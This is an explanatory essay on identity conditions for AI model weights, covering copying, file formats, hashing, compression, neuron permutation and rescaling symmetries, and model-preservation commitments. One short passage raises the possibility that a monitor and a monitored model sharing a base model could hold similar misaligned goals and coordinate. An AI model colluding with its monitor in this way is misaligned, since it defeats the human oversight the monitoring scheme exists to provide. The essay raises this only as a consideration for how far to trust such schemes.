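# When are two sets of weights the same AI model? Copying, permutation, quantization and hardware

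## Weights, models and what an identity condition has to do

A trained neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators, consists of a long ordered list of numbers, called the *weights*, and a fixed recipe, called the *architecture*, for combining those numbers with an input to produce an output. Engineers write the architecture, and training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the outputs. Because the weights hold nearly everything a network has learned, people tend to call them the model. They say that a company has "released the model" when it publishes the weights, or that a thief has "stolen the model" by copying them.

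This way of talking works until people copy the weights from disk to disk, reorder them, round them to save memory, delete some of them or run them on different chips. Whether the result is still the same model depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what "the same model" means. Clarifying that meaning requires a few concepts from philosophy.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, give the size of a language model as its number of parameters: the weights proper, which multiply, and the biases, which shift a sum up or down. ("Weights" here covers both.) Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion of them. Nobody can follow 405 billion numbers, but six are enough to show most of what matters. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, two "hidden units" between input and output, and one output y:

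h1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + 3x2), y = 4h1 + 5h2.

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For the input (1, 1), h1 is ReLU(1) = 1 and h2 is ReLU(4) = 4, so y = 4 + 20 = 24. Computing an output from an input in this way is called a *forward pass*. The weights of this network are the list (2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 5), and every bias is zero. The architecture is everything else: how many units there are, what connects to what, where ReLU is applied, and which connection each position in the list belongs to.

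The list of numbers alone is not a model. For the input (1, 3), the first sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, and the second is 10, so y = 4 × 0 + 5 × 10 = 50. Without the ReLU, the same six numbers would give 4 × (−1) + 5 × 10 = 46. For the input (1, 1), both sums are positive, so leaving out the ReLU would not change y.

A *checkpoint file* is a physical record of the weights on some storage medium, in some format. The six numbers above could be stored on a laptop and a memory stick, and written on the back of an envelope. Unlike the list of numbers itself, each record has a location and can be physically destroyed.

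A language model follows the same scheme on a much larger scale. Its input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every possible next token. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, after "So long and thanks for" the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The weights and architecture therefore define a mapping from text to probabilities. To produce text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs another forward pass. The choice of token usually involves chance, so different replies to the same question don't show that they came from different models. Jurafsky and Martin also point out that a prompt changes only the context and the network's temporary internal values, so a conversation doesn't alter the weights.

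### One thing, or two things alike

"Same" has two meanings that are easily confused. *Numerical identity* is the relation that everything has to itself and to nothing else. *Qualitative identity* means sharing properties, and it comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* gives the example that two poodles have more of it than a poodle and a Great Dane. Two checkpoint files with the same contents on different disks are qualitatively identical in their contents but numerically distinct, since one can be deleted while the other remains.

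The main tool for telling things apart is Leibniz's law, which says that if x and y are the same thing, they cannot differ in any respect. People mostly use it to infer from a difference that x and y are two things. If one file is in Dublin and the other is in Oregon, they differ in location, so there are two files. This does not show that there are two models, because location may be a property of the file and not of the model recorded in it.

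Philosophers handle this by distinguishing *types* from *tokens*. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* starts with a note to a child that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains four words if one counts inscriptions (tokens), and two if one counts the repeatable words they are instances of (types). The terms come from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who observed in 1906 that a page may contain about twenty *the*s although English has only one word "the". Because "token" already means a piece of text in the vocabulary of language models, "copy" is a safer word for a token of a model.

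Ordinary statements about models are often about types. "Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters" describes a type, not the file on a particular disk. Similarly, Liebesman points out that *War and Peace* has gone through thousands of printings, though no single copy has. But knowing that a model is a type doesn't tell us which type it is. One file is an instance of a string of bytes, a list of numbers and an input-output function, and another file may share the function but not the list. The bytes don't settle which of these types is the model, just as the ink on a page doesn't settle whether "colour" and "color" are one word or two.

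### The pattern from Frege

The German logician Gottlob Frege met a similar difficulty in 1884, with abstract objects such as numbers and the directions of lines. Nobody can lay two directions side by side and compare them. Lines are easier to deal with, and Frege used them to state when directions are the same:

the direction of a is the direction of b if and only if a is parallel to b.

This is a *two-level* identity condition. The left side is about directions and the right side is about lines, which are a different sort of thing. A *one-level* condition stays with the same things throughout, as when mathematicians count sets as identical if and only if they have the same members. For models the two-level pattern gives:

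the model of x is the model of y if and only if R(x, y).

Here x and y are particular copies, each with a weights file, an architecture, a machine that runs it and a history. R is a relation between copies that we can state without already knowing what a model is. The dispute is over which relation R should be.

Williamson (1991), in *Fregean directions*, separates two questions that Frege's sentence might answer: when do lines have the same direction, and when are directions identical? "When they are parallel" answers only the first. Similarly, there is a simple one-level condition for two sets of weights to be identical, which is that the lists have the same length and the same number at every position. The more interesting question is when two sets of weights, possibly quite different as lists, have the same model.

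R must be an *equivalence relation*, because identity is one. This means that everything bears R to itself, that R holds in both directions, and that it carries over along chains (transitivity). Suppose R held between a and b and between b and c, but not between a and c. Then the model of a would be the model of b, and the model of b would be the model of c, yet the model of a would not be the model of c, which is a contradiction. Defining R as "has the same such-and-such" guarantees all three features. *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (2026), a paper in learning theory, uses a definition of this kind, on which two weight settings are behaviorally equivalent if a map from settings to predictive behavior gives the same value for both.

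An identity condition for models must be an equivalence relation, but that is not sufficient. "Has the same number of weights as" is an equivalence relation, but it is a hopeless account of when two models are the same. The choice should also depend partly on what one wants to be able to say about models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a language that cannot distinguish people with equal incomes. In that language "has the same income as" behaves just like identity, and W. V. Quine proposed reading such a language as being about income groups rather than people. Similarly, someone who can speak only of inputs and outputs cannot distinguish weight settings that produce the same input-output mapping. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes a similar point in the notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), which says that if weight settings count as equivalent exactly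 when they produce the same mapping, then the mapping can at best identify a whole class of equivalent settings, never one member of it. An engineer who edits individual weights needs a language that can distinguish those settings, and will therefore count more models.

A two-level condition settles when models are the same but leaves open what a model is. A model could be the whole class of R-related weight settings or one member picked out by some rule, and the condition would hold either way. The condition also may not give us a way to test whether two models are the same. Frege asked for a criterion that decides every case, even where nobody has the means to apply it. For example, "the same output for every possible input" is a clear condition, but no one could check it input by input.

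### Seven candidates for R

- *Same bytes*: the two checkpoint files match bit for bit.
- *Same numbers*: the same weight stands at every position, whatever the file format.
- *Same up to a function-preserving transformation*: a stated kind of change that cannot affect the function, such as listing the hidden units in another order, turns one list into the other.
- *Same function in exact arithmetic*: with no rounding anywhere, both would give the same output for every input.
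- *Same function as executed*: on the actual machines and software, rounding included, both give the same output for every input.
- *Same within a tolerance*: the weights, or the outputs, differ by no more than a stated amount.
- *Same lineage*: both come out of one history of training and copying.

If the architecture and the file-reading rules are fixed, the first four conditions run from strictest to loosest. Two sets of weights with the same bytes have the same numbers. Sets with the same numbers are the same up to a transformation, because the transformation can be the one that changes nothing. Sets that are the same up to a transformation compute the same function in exact arithmetic. None of the reverse implications holds. For example, two formats can record the same numbers in different bytes, and swapping the hidden units of the small network gives the list (1, 3, 2, −1, 5, 4), which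 differs from the original at every position but computes the same function.

The last step is less obvious. Add a third hidden unit, ReLU(7x1 + 2x2), and give it an output weight of zero. Changing the 7 to an 8 leaves the function alone, but no reordering or rescaling of units turns the one list into the other. That example looks like cheating, since the third unit does nothing and one could simply remove it. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that the gap does not always come from idle units: some networks from which nobody can remove a neuron still have redundancy beyond reordering and rescaling. (If the stated family includes *every* function-preserving change, the third and fourth relations coincide.)

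Computers round intermediate results when they run a model, so two lists of weights that define the same function in exact arithmetic can give slightly different outputs, and two functions that differ by less than the rounding can give the same outputs. Even identical weights are guaranteed to run identically only if the machine and the software also behave identically, and these may vary from one run to the next. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists nondeterminism in the provider's software and hardware, along with deliberate randomness, among the reasons a repeated request can return a different answer.

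Tolerance is looser than exact sameness of whatever one measures, since two things that match exactly are at distance zero and so pass any tolerance. The choice of what to measure matters, because the original small network and its swapped version are at distance zero in their outputs, while some of their weights differ by 4. Tolerance is also the only candidate on the list that fails transitivity outright, because several small differences can add up to one that exceeds the tolerance.

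Lineage is logically independent of all the others. The essay *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* separates "parameter identity", which requires identical weights, from "pretrain identity", which requires only a shared pretraining run, the long first phase of training. A model and its fine-tuned version (the result of further, usually shorter training) share that run but have different weights and usually compute different functions. Somebody who had never heard of the network above could also type (2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 5) into a computer and get the same weights with no common history. With billions of weights this won't happen unless one run repeats the other exactly, but the example only needs to be logically possible. Lineage also needs a more precise definition before it can serve as R. "Descends from" holds in only one direction. "Shares an ancestor with" fails if someone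 averages two unrelated networks into a third, because each shares an ancestor with the third but they share none with each other. "Comes from the same pretraining run" works when each model comes from exactly one such run.

European law uses something close to a lineage rule. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose AI models, an outside company that modifies a model takes on a model provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that this threshold applies only to such downstream companies, and that anything the original provider does after the large pretraining run starts is part of the same model's lifecycle. If the original provider and an outside company did the same heavy fine-tuning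 and got the same numbers, only the outside company would have a new model, and no relation between bytes, numbers or functions could distinguish the two cases.

Researchers also adjust R to fit their purposes. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, count two models as equivalent if one function is a positive multiple of the other. By that standard, the small network is equivalent to a version with output weights 8 and 10, which gives 48 where the original gives 24. This standard suits the study of internal mechanisms but not uses that depend on the exact output.

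### What depends on the answer

The choice of identity condition matters in practice when a company promises to preserve a model. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. If the condition is sameness of function, a reordered list of the weights would serve the purpose of that promise. A rounded copy, which takes less space, would do so only if the condition allows small differences in function. Under any of the functional relations, the weights are useless without the architecture, as in the example of 46 above. For a different reason, the European Commission requires providers to publish the architecture and information on usage along with the weights to qualify for its open-source exemptions.

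An identity condition also has to let us count models. Some safety schemes use one AI system to monitor another for sabotage, and developers may fine-tune both from the same base model. Whether they count as one AI or two affects how far to trust the scheme, because models with a shared training history might have similar misaligned goals and find it easier to coordinate, as *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* argues. Regulators also have to count models, since each new one requires its own paperwork. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, concedes that there is "no objective and meaningful choice" of the point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. It proposes measuring the change in behavior and leaves the threshold to policymakers.

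Most customers never see any weights. They send text to a provider's interface (an API) and get text back. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited 24 endpoints of unofficial resellers and found that 11 of them (45.83%) failed a check of whether their answers carried the statistical fingerprint of the advertised model. On a set of medical questions, what the resellers sold as Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 37%, against 83.82% through Google's own interface. A gap that large leaves little room for dispute, but a *quantized* version of the model the customer ordered, with each weight rounded to take up fewer bits, is a harder case. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this as a possible substitution, along with smaller models and models from other families. The customer has received a different model if R is sameness of numbers, but the right one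 if R is lineage. If R allows a tolerance, the answer depends on how much rounding the parties would accept.

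## The parameter vector and its copies on disk

A customer who downloads a model has a file to examine, unlike one who sends text to a provider. Comparing two such files byte by byte is easy, but finding out whether they record the same weights takes more work, because very different files can hold the same numbers.

### Different bytes, same numbers

Many developers publish weights in a format called safetensors. According to the format's documentation, Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first 8 bytes of a file give the length of a header. The header is readable text that lists each *tensor* (a rectangular block of weights) with its name, number format, shape and position. It may also contain free-form notes and be padded with spaces. The weights follow the header, packed without gaps.

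The small network from the previous section would need two tensors, one for the hidden units (2, −1, 1, 3) and one for the output (4, 5). Adding a note about the licence, padding the header, or putting the output tensor first and adjusting the positions would each change the file but not the weights. Storing each number in 32 bits instead of 16 would double the space the weights take up without changing their values.

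People usually compare large files by their hashes. A *cryptographic hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, while changing a single bit gives one that looks unrelated. There are more possible files than strings, so some different files must share a hash, but for a good hash function nobody knows how to find such a pair. The Library of Congress' *The is of the Digital Object and the is of the Artifact* (2012) rates hashes above DNA as identifiers, at least where nobody has tampered with the files. Matching hashes are therefore excellent evidence that two files contain the same bytes. A mismatch is much weaker evidence that the weights differ, since the files might differ only in the licence note.

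In *Broken on Arrival*, an audit of quantized files in public registries, Patodiya (2026) rebuilt four registry files of the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from the original weights. All 434 tensors matched, and each registry file gave byte-for-byte the same answers as its rebuild on 15 test tasks. The files still differed in their metadata, which included names, licence details and default settings. The first version of the check hashed the tensors in file order and wrongly reported every rebuild as distinct. Patodiya also found that the registry's file for another model, phi3.5, had the same bytes as two uploads under unrelated names and the same tensors as a third. File hashes would detect only the first two duplicates.

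Engineers who store models have a financial reason to care about this. *TensorDex* (2026) points out that if two files differ by even one byte, hashing them whole won't reveal what they share. The storage system in *ZipLLM* (2025) hashes each tensor separately, which lets it find duplicates across files and repositories. But the same numbers stored in 16 bits and in 32 bits still have different hashes. To test whether two files contain the same numbers, one has to decode both into a common format, match up the tensors and compare them.

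Renear and Dubin (2003), in *Towards Identity Conditions for Digital Documents*, found a similar problem with texts. A different character encoding changes the bits but not the document. Comparing characters helps, but it still flags harmless changes in how the markup lists its attributes. Standardizing the markup helps further, but two markup vocabularies can describe the same paragraph differently. Renear and Dubin conclude that integrity checks on bits report too many changes. Weights are easier to compare in one respect, because decoding them gives a definite list of numbers.

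### Compression without loss

Compression changes the bytes more drastically. Most recent language models store each weight in a 16-bit format called BFloat16, with 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the mantissa. The value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.mantissa,

where the mantissa is a binary fraction. The weight 3 is 1.5 × 2, so it has sign 0, exponent 128 and mantissa 1000000, which stands for one half.

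The exponent gives the rough size of a weight, and most weights in a trained network have similar sizes. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, found that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur at all. In the models that *ZipServ* (2026) examined, the seven commonest exponents cover over 95% of the weights. The *entropy* of such a distribution,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

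with p the share of each value, is the smallest average number of bits that a code for single values can get away with. For the exponents it is about 2.6 bits instead of 8. The signs and mantissas are spread almost evenly, so they offer next to no savings, and a weight needs roughly 1 + 7 + 2.6 = 10.6 bits instead of 16. This has little to do with language. *LCT* (2026) gives almost the same exponent entropy, 2.545 bits, for numbers drawn from an ordinary bell curve.

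DFloat11, a format from Zhang, Sui and colleagues, gives shorter codes to more common exponents. It cuts the memory that Llama 3.1 405B needs from about 812 to 551 gigabytes. When the model runs, the software decodes each block of weights just before using it and then discards the decoded copy. The outputs match the original's bit for bit. The compressed model is therefore the same as the original if we compare the numbers it encodes, even though the stored bytes differ.

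### What the numbers need in order to compute anything

An uncompressed file needs a decoder, just as a compressed one does. Another common 16-bit format, FP16, has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits. If software reads BFloat16 values as FP16, the bits that stood for 3 stand for 2.125, and the list (2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 5) becomes (2, −1.875, 1.875, 2.125, 2.25, 2.3125). For the input (1, 1), the small network then gives about 9.5 instead of 24. The decoder must also read the values in the right order. Safetensors stores a table row by row, so a program that read the hidden tensor column by column would swap the −1 and the 1, and the network would give 22 instead of 24.

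Suppose the software decodes every number correctly, but someone puts the six numbers into a different architecture, with one input x and three hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(2x), h2 = ReLU(−x), h3 = ReLU(x), y = 3h1 + 4h2 + 5h3.

For x = 1 this gives 6 + 0 + 5 = 11, and the network cannot take the pair (1, 1) as an input. Nothing in the list determines which architecture to use. For any function, someone could write a recipe that computes it from these six numbers, even if the recipe has to ignore them.

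The tensor shapes in a safetensors header rule out some architectures, but they don't show where the network applies ReLU. Some other formats hold more information. Hugging Face notes that TensorFlow's SavedModel format includes the computation graph, and that pickle, PyTorch's default format, can run arbitrary code. This makes pickle files dangerous to download, and Hugging Face built safetensors largely to replace them.

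A language model also needs a tokenizer and a prompt template. The *tokenizer* cuts text into tokens and assigns each one a number, which the network uses to look up a row of weights. The *prompt template* surrounds the user's message with the markers used in training. Patodiya tested two files of the programming model deepseek-coder-6.7B that came without a template, so the software used a generic one. They solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks, and most of their answers to a shorter test continued into invented turns of conversation. With the right template, the same two files solved 98 and 101. The evidence on tokenizers is less clear. The files of a smaller model in the same family lack a tokenizer setting, which changes 6 to 8% of the prompt's tokens, and they perform badly. But other files that lack the setting work well, and Patodiya does not identify the cause.

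The line between weights and architecture is partly a matter of convention. An engineer could write the 4 in the small network into the program as a constant, which would leave five weights and the same outputs. An identity condition based on function therefore has to apply to weights and architecture together, and one based on numbers has to hold the architecture fixed. The tokenizer belongs to the model if the function takes text as input, but not if it takes token numbers.

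The template is the most doubtful case. People often change the text before a user's message without thinking they have switched models, and a template is more text of the same kind. Still, anyone who judged the deepseek files by their first scores would have badly misjudged the model. It seems best to treat the template as part of the instructions for using the model, which are needed to find out what it can do.

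### If someone deletes every file

As Wiggershaus (2025) notes, earlier studies put computer programs in almost every ontological category, so there is no standard theory to apply to models. Two cases help distinguish the categories a model might belong to. In the first, someone deletes every file that records a model's weights, and the same numbers later reappear. In the second, someone edits one of the files but not the others.

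If the model is an abstract type, the list of numbers itself, then deleting every copy doesn't affect it. The list (2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 5) is a mathematical object that nobody can create or destroy. Training finds the model, and recovery after deletion gives it a copy again. This view is consistent, but it implies that no company has ever created a model.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman called a work of art *autographic* if even its most exact duplicate does not count as genuine, and *allographic* otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* explains. In *Are digital images allographic?*, D'Cruz and Magnus (2014) imagine a student who duplicates Edward Hopper's painting *Nighthawks*. Theduplicate isn't a Hopper, however good it is, but if the student copies out a poem by Ezra Pound, the copy is an instance of Pound's poem. Poems have a notation, which settles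 which features matter, and for Goodman the identity of an allographic work does not depend on how anyone produced the copy. Weights also have a notation, so they look allographic. If they are, the recovered numbers are the same model, however they were recovered.

But autographic works can have many instances too. Every print from Rembrandt's original plate is genuine, while an indistinguishable print from another plate is not. If models are like prints, then every file that descends from the original by copying is genuine, including a thief's copy. The two views differ only when the numbers are recovered by something other than ordinary copying. A technician might reconstruct them from magnetic traces on a discarded disk, or the company might repeat the training run exactly and get the same numbers. Both methods bring the model back if models are like poems, but only the reconstruction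 does if they are like prints.

D'Cruz and Magnus suggest a way to keep both intuitions. They think talk about an allographic work can refer to either a formal structure or a historical product. A model's number of parameters is part of its structure, and its training date is part of its history. The repeated training run restores the structure but not the historical product.

Irmak (2012), in *Software is an Abstract Artifact*, treats a piece of software as a single thing that has no location but that people can create and destroy. On this account, software begins to exist when its authors come up with an algorithm and write it down, intending to make software. It ceases to exist only when its authors no longer exist, all copies are gone, nobody will ever run it again and nobody remembers it. If other people then come up with the same algorithm, they create new software, even if they give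 it the old name.

For weights, this has the odd result that a model would survive the deletion of every file as long as its engineers were alive. Irmak includes the authors because they might write another copy. That works for a short program, but nobody can write out 405 billion numbers from memory, and the engineers wrote only the training procedure that set them. A better rule for weights would be that a model is gone when nobody could recover the numbers from any remaining record. The traces on the discarded disk would then keep the model in existence. Whether repeating the training run could revive a model after the last trace had gone depends on how much origin matters.

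### If someone edits one file

Suppose someone changes the 5 to a 6 in one copy of the small network. For the input (1, 1), that copy now gives 28, while the others still give 24. The file has changed, but it is less clear whether a model has, because the file now stores a different list of parameters and neither list has itself changed. The file stored (2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 5) before the edit and stores (2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 6) now.

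*Documents Cannot Be Edited* (Renear and Wickett, 2009) presents three claims that cannot all be true: documents are strings, strings cannot be modified, and documents can be modified. The same puzzle arises for models if we replace "strings" with "lists of numbers". One response is that a document is a physical thing, which can change. But then ten files with the same weights would be ten models, and it would be hard to say what they have in common. A second is that an editor only selects a different string, which already existed. A third is that a document is a social object made up of different strings at different times. This would suit an update that replaced every copy at once, but if only one file were edited, the object would have to consist of two different lists at the same time.

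Renear and Wickett also consider the idea that a document is a string in a particular role. A string can become a document much as a person can become a student. This seems to fit weights fairly well. Training doesn't create the list but makes it a model, because people start using it as one. After the edit, the old list keeps its role through the other files, and the new list becomes a second model if anyone uses the edited file. The role view also handles the deletion case sensibly, since the list loses its role and regains it on recovery.

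Irmak would probably call the edited file a new version of the same software. Windows 7 remained the same software through frequent updates, and Firefox 6.0.2 is the same program as 6.0.1 with two bugs fixed. This resembles the European rule that treats an original provider's further training as part of the same model's lifecycle. On this view, however, two files can be the same model and produce different outputs. A long series of small updates is also a problem. If each update preserves identity, so does the whole series, yet Irmak allows that someone might hesitate to call Firefox 2.2.2 and Firefox 6.0.2 the same software, even though such a series connects them.

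In *The Logic of Identity and Copy for Computational Artefacts*, Angius and Primiero (2018) classify copies by their behavior and set aside identity over time. An *exact copy* has all and only the behaviors of the original. An *inexact copy* has all of them and possibly more, and an *approximate copy* has some of them. Only exact copying is an equivalence relation, because inexact copying is not symmetric and approximate copying is not transitive. The edited network is an approximate copy. For example, it still outputs 12 for the input (1, −1), because the second hidden unit is zero.

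Angius and Primiero define these relations through specifications, which state what a program is supposed to do. Nobody has written a detailed specification for a language model, and the only complete statement of its behavior is its weights and architecture. The released weights could serve as the specification, so that a corrupted copy counts as faulty. If each file supplied its own specification, a file with a corrupted weight would count as a flawless implementation of something else. Even with the released weights as the specification, being close to it may not be enough. In *Copying safety and liveness properties of computational artefacts* (2022), Angius and Primiero show that copies don't necessarily preserve guarantees that something bad never happens or that something good eventually does.

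### What Anthropic promised to keep

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its released models and, from then on, of models in significant internal use. The promise makes most sense as a commitment that, until the company ceases to exist, there will be at least one record from which someone can recover the numbers exactly. A promise to preserve the list of numbers as a mathematical object would be empty, because nobody could break it. It can hardly be a promise to preserve a particular file either, since disks wear out and the company will have to move its data.

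Losslessly compressing the weights or converting them to a new file format would change the file's hash but not the parameter vector. A better test of whether two copies have the same weights would be to compare hashes of the decoded numbers in a fixed order and format. Ordinary file hashes would still be useful for detecting data corruption on disk.

Anthropic wants to keep "the ability to make past models available again", a hope that its *Model deprecations* page repeats, but it would need more than the weights to do this. It would also need working code for the architecture, the convention for reading the numbers, the tokenizer, the prompt template and the settings for picking tokens. To bring back the product that people remember, it would also need any standing instructions that came before each conversation. Anthropic mentions none of these in its commitment, although it does promise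 to keep a report on each model and interviews with it. It presumably has all these other components while a model is in service, but the code depends on other software, which may stop working over the years.

A LessWrong reader commenting on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* suggests restarting old models occasionally, and adds that this would cost more if the software they depend on were hard to install. The reader is concerned with the models' self-preservation, but regular restarts would also reveal whether anything was missing. To check that a restored model runs as before, someone would also have to keep a set of inputs with the original outputs.

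Keeping a model in service avoids much of this problem. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. It was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Anthropic usually shuts old models down entirely but made an exception for Opus 3, without making a similar commitment for future models.

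Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lapses if the company disappears, so Zvi Mowshowitz proposes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* arranging for others to take over the preservation in that case.

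## Neuron permutation and rescaling: different numbers, same function

Comparing decoded numbers ignores differences in file format, but it is still too strict for anyone who cares only about what a network computes. *Function-preserving transformations*, such as swapping the two hidden units of the small network, can change every number in the list without changing the output, at least when nothing is rounded.

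### Swapping and rescaling

The small network computes h1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + 3x2) and y = 4h1 + 5h2. Swapping the hidden units together with their outgoing weights gives

h1 = ReLU(x1 + 3x2), h2 = ReLU(2x1 − x2), y = 5h1 + 4h2.

For the input (1, 1), h1 is now 4 and h2 is 1, so y = 20 + 4 = 24, as before. The outgoing weights have to move with their units, because otherwise y would be 4 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 21.

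Now go back to the original network, double the incoming weights of h1 and halve its outgoing weight:

h1 = ReLU(4x1 − 2x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + 3x2), y = 2h1 + 5h2.

For (1, 1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 4, so y = 4 + 20 = 24 again. Rescaling leaves the output unchanged for every input because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) whenever c is positive. This fails for negative c. With a factor of −1, h1 would be ReLU(−2x1 + x2) with an outgoing weight of −4, and the input (1, 1) would give 0 + 20 = 20 instead of 24.

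Swapping provides only one alternative list. Rescaling provides infinitely many, since each hidden unit can have any positive factor.

### The general formula and the number of orderings

A network with one hidden layer computes

y = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are biases, and σ is the *activation function*, such as ReLU, which acts on each hidden unit separately. A *permutation matrix* P has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying a list by P reorders it, and multiplying by the transpose Pᵀ restores the old order. To reorder the hidden units, replace

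W₁ by PW₁, b₁ by Pb₁, and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ.

Applying σ and then reordering gives the same result as reordering and then applying σ, so P and Pᵀ cancel:

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂ = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = y.

Rescaling replaces P with a diagonal matrix D that has positive diagonal entries, and Pᵀ with D⁻¹. In a deeper network, a weight matrix between two hidden layers has a permutation on each side, one for its input units and one for its output units.

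A layer of n units has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orderings, and an engineer can reorder each hidden layer independently. A network with hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L therefore has at least

n₁! × n₂! × … × n_L!

weight settings with the same function, provided that no two units in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias. For the small network this is 2. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, give the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, as 3,072 units wide. One such layer has about 2 × 10^9381 orderings, and the model has twelve of them, which makes about 10^112,576 in total. GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards.

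### Which activation functions allow rescaling

Reordering works whenever every unit in a layer uses the same activation function, but rescaling also depends on which function that is. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives a general rule: a change to the incoming weights is harmless if the outgoing weights can be adjusted to undo its effect on the activation function's output. With ReLU, doubling the input doubles the output, so halving the outgoing weights undoes the change. If the activation function squares its input, doubling the input quadruples the output, so the outgoing weights have to be divided by 4. The S-shaped function tanh, common in older networks, allows a change of sign because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), but it allows no other rescaling.

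GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that GPT-2 uses, allows neither. It multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU(1) ≈ 0.841 and GELU(2) ≈ 1.954, which is more than twice as large. If the small network used GELU, its output for (1, 1) would be about 23.36, and doubling h1's incoming weights while halving its outgoing weight would raise the output to 23.91.

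Many recent language models use SwiGLU, where each hidden unit computes two weighted sums. The unit passes one of them, the gate, through a smooth curve called SiLU and multiplies the result by the other, linear sum. Doubling the weights of the linear sum exactly doubles the unit's output, whatever the gate's value, so halving the outgoing weights keeps the network's function the same. Any other nonzero factor works too, even a negative one. Doubling the gate's weights doesn't simply double the output, because SiLU(1) is about 0.731 and SiLU(2) is about 1.762, which is more than twice as much.

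The weights in a language model's last layer can also change without changing its output probabilities. The last layer gives every possible next token a score, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Adding the same amount to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels out in the division. Adding any fixed vector to every token's row of weights in the last layer shifts all the scores equally in this way, so the probabilities stay the same.

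### Attention heads

Most language models are *transformers*, which alternate feed-forward layers with *attention* layers, where each token collects information from other tokens. An attention layer has several *heads*, each with four matrices. The matrices W^Q and W^K turn a token's vector x into a *query* and a *key*. To decide how much token m should take from token n, the head multiplies m's query by n's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Softmax turns these scores into proportions, and the head uses them to average the tokens' *values*, xW^V. Finally W^O converts the average back to the full width of the token's vector. Leaving aside a fixed scaling factor, the head's output for token m is

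Σₙ softmaxₙ(x_m W^Q (W^K)ᵀ x_nᵀ) · x_n W^V W^O.

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't matter. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, which can be ordered in 12! = 479,001,600 ways.

The query and key matrices allow much more freedom, because they appear only in the product W^Q(W^K)ᵀ, with no activation function in between. Suppose a head with two coordinates has the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 4), so the score is 3 + 8 = 11. If we add the second coordinate of every query to the first, and subtract the first coordinate of every key from the second, the query becomes (3, 2) and the key becomes (3, 1), but the score is still 9 + 2 = 11. In general, for any invertible matrix M, we can replace W^Q by W^QMᵀ and W^K by W^KM⁻¹. Likewise, for any invertible N, we can replace the value matrix W^V by W^VN and the output matrix W^O by N⁻¹W^O. These are *changes of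 basis*, because they express the same quantities in different coordinates. LoRA adapters, which fine-tune a matrix W by adding a product UV of two thin matrices, have this freedom too, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Two adapters with entirely different numbers can therefore make the same change to a model.

Each attention head needs its own change of basis. Kozyra and Bronstein found that an earlier method of representing networks as graphs allowed shuffling coordinates between heads, which changes the function, and ruled out some reorderings that preserve it.

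The token vectors also have a basis. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, the *residual stream*, through *skip connections*. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) shows that these connections force any rotation of the stream to be the same at every layer, so it counts only once for the whole model. The rotation must also be compatible with the normalization steps, which rescale the vector before each layer uses it. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026), the rotation strictly works only with a simple type of normalization called RMSNorm, and a network that uses the older LayerNorm must be rewritten first.

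In *Symmetries of Neural Networks*, Shalizi argues that being able to rotate a network's internal coordinates without changing its function is a good reason not to interpret individual units as particular features. If one unit responds to a certain face, an equivalent network may have no single unit that does. This seems right for coordinates of the residual stream or of a query. The argument is much weaker for hidden units with ReLU or GELU, because the known general transformations that preserve the function can move or rescale such a unit but cannot mix it with other units.

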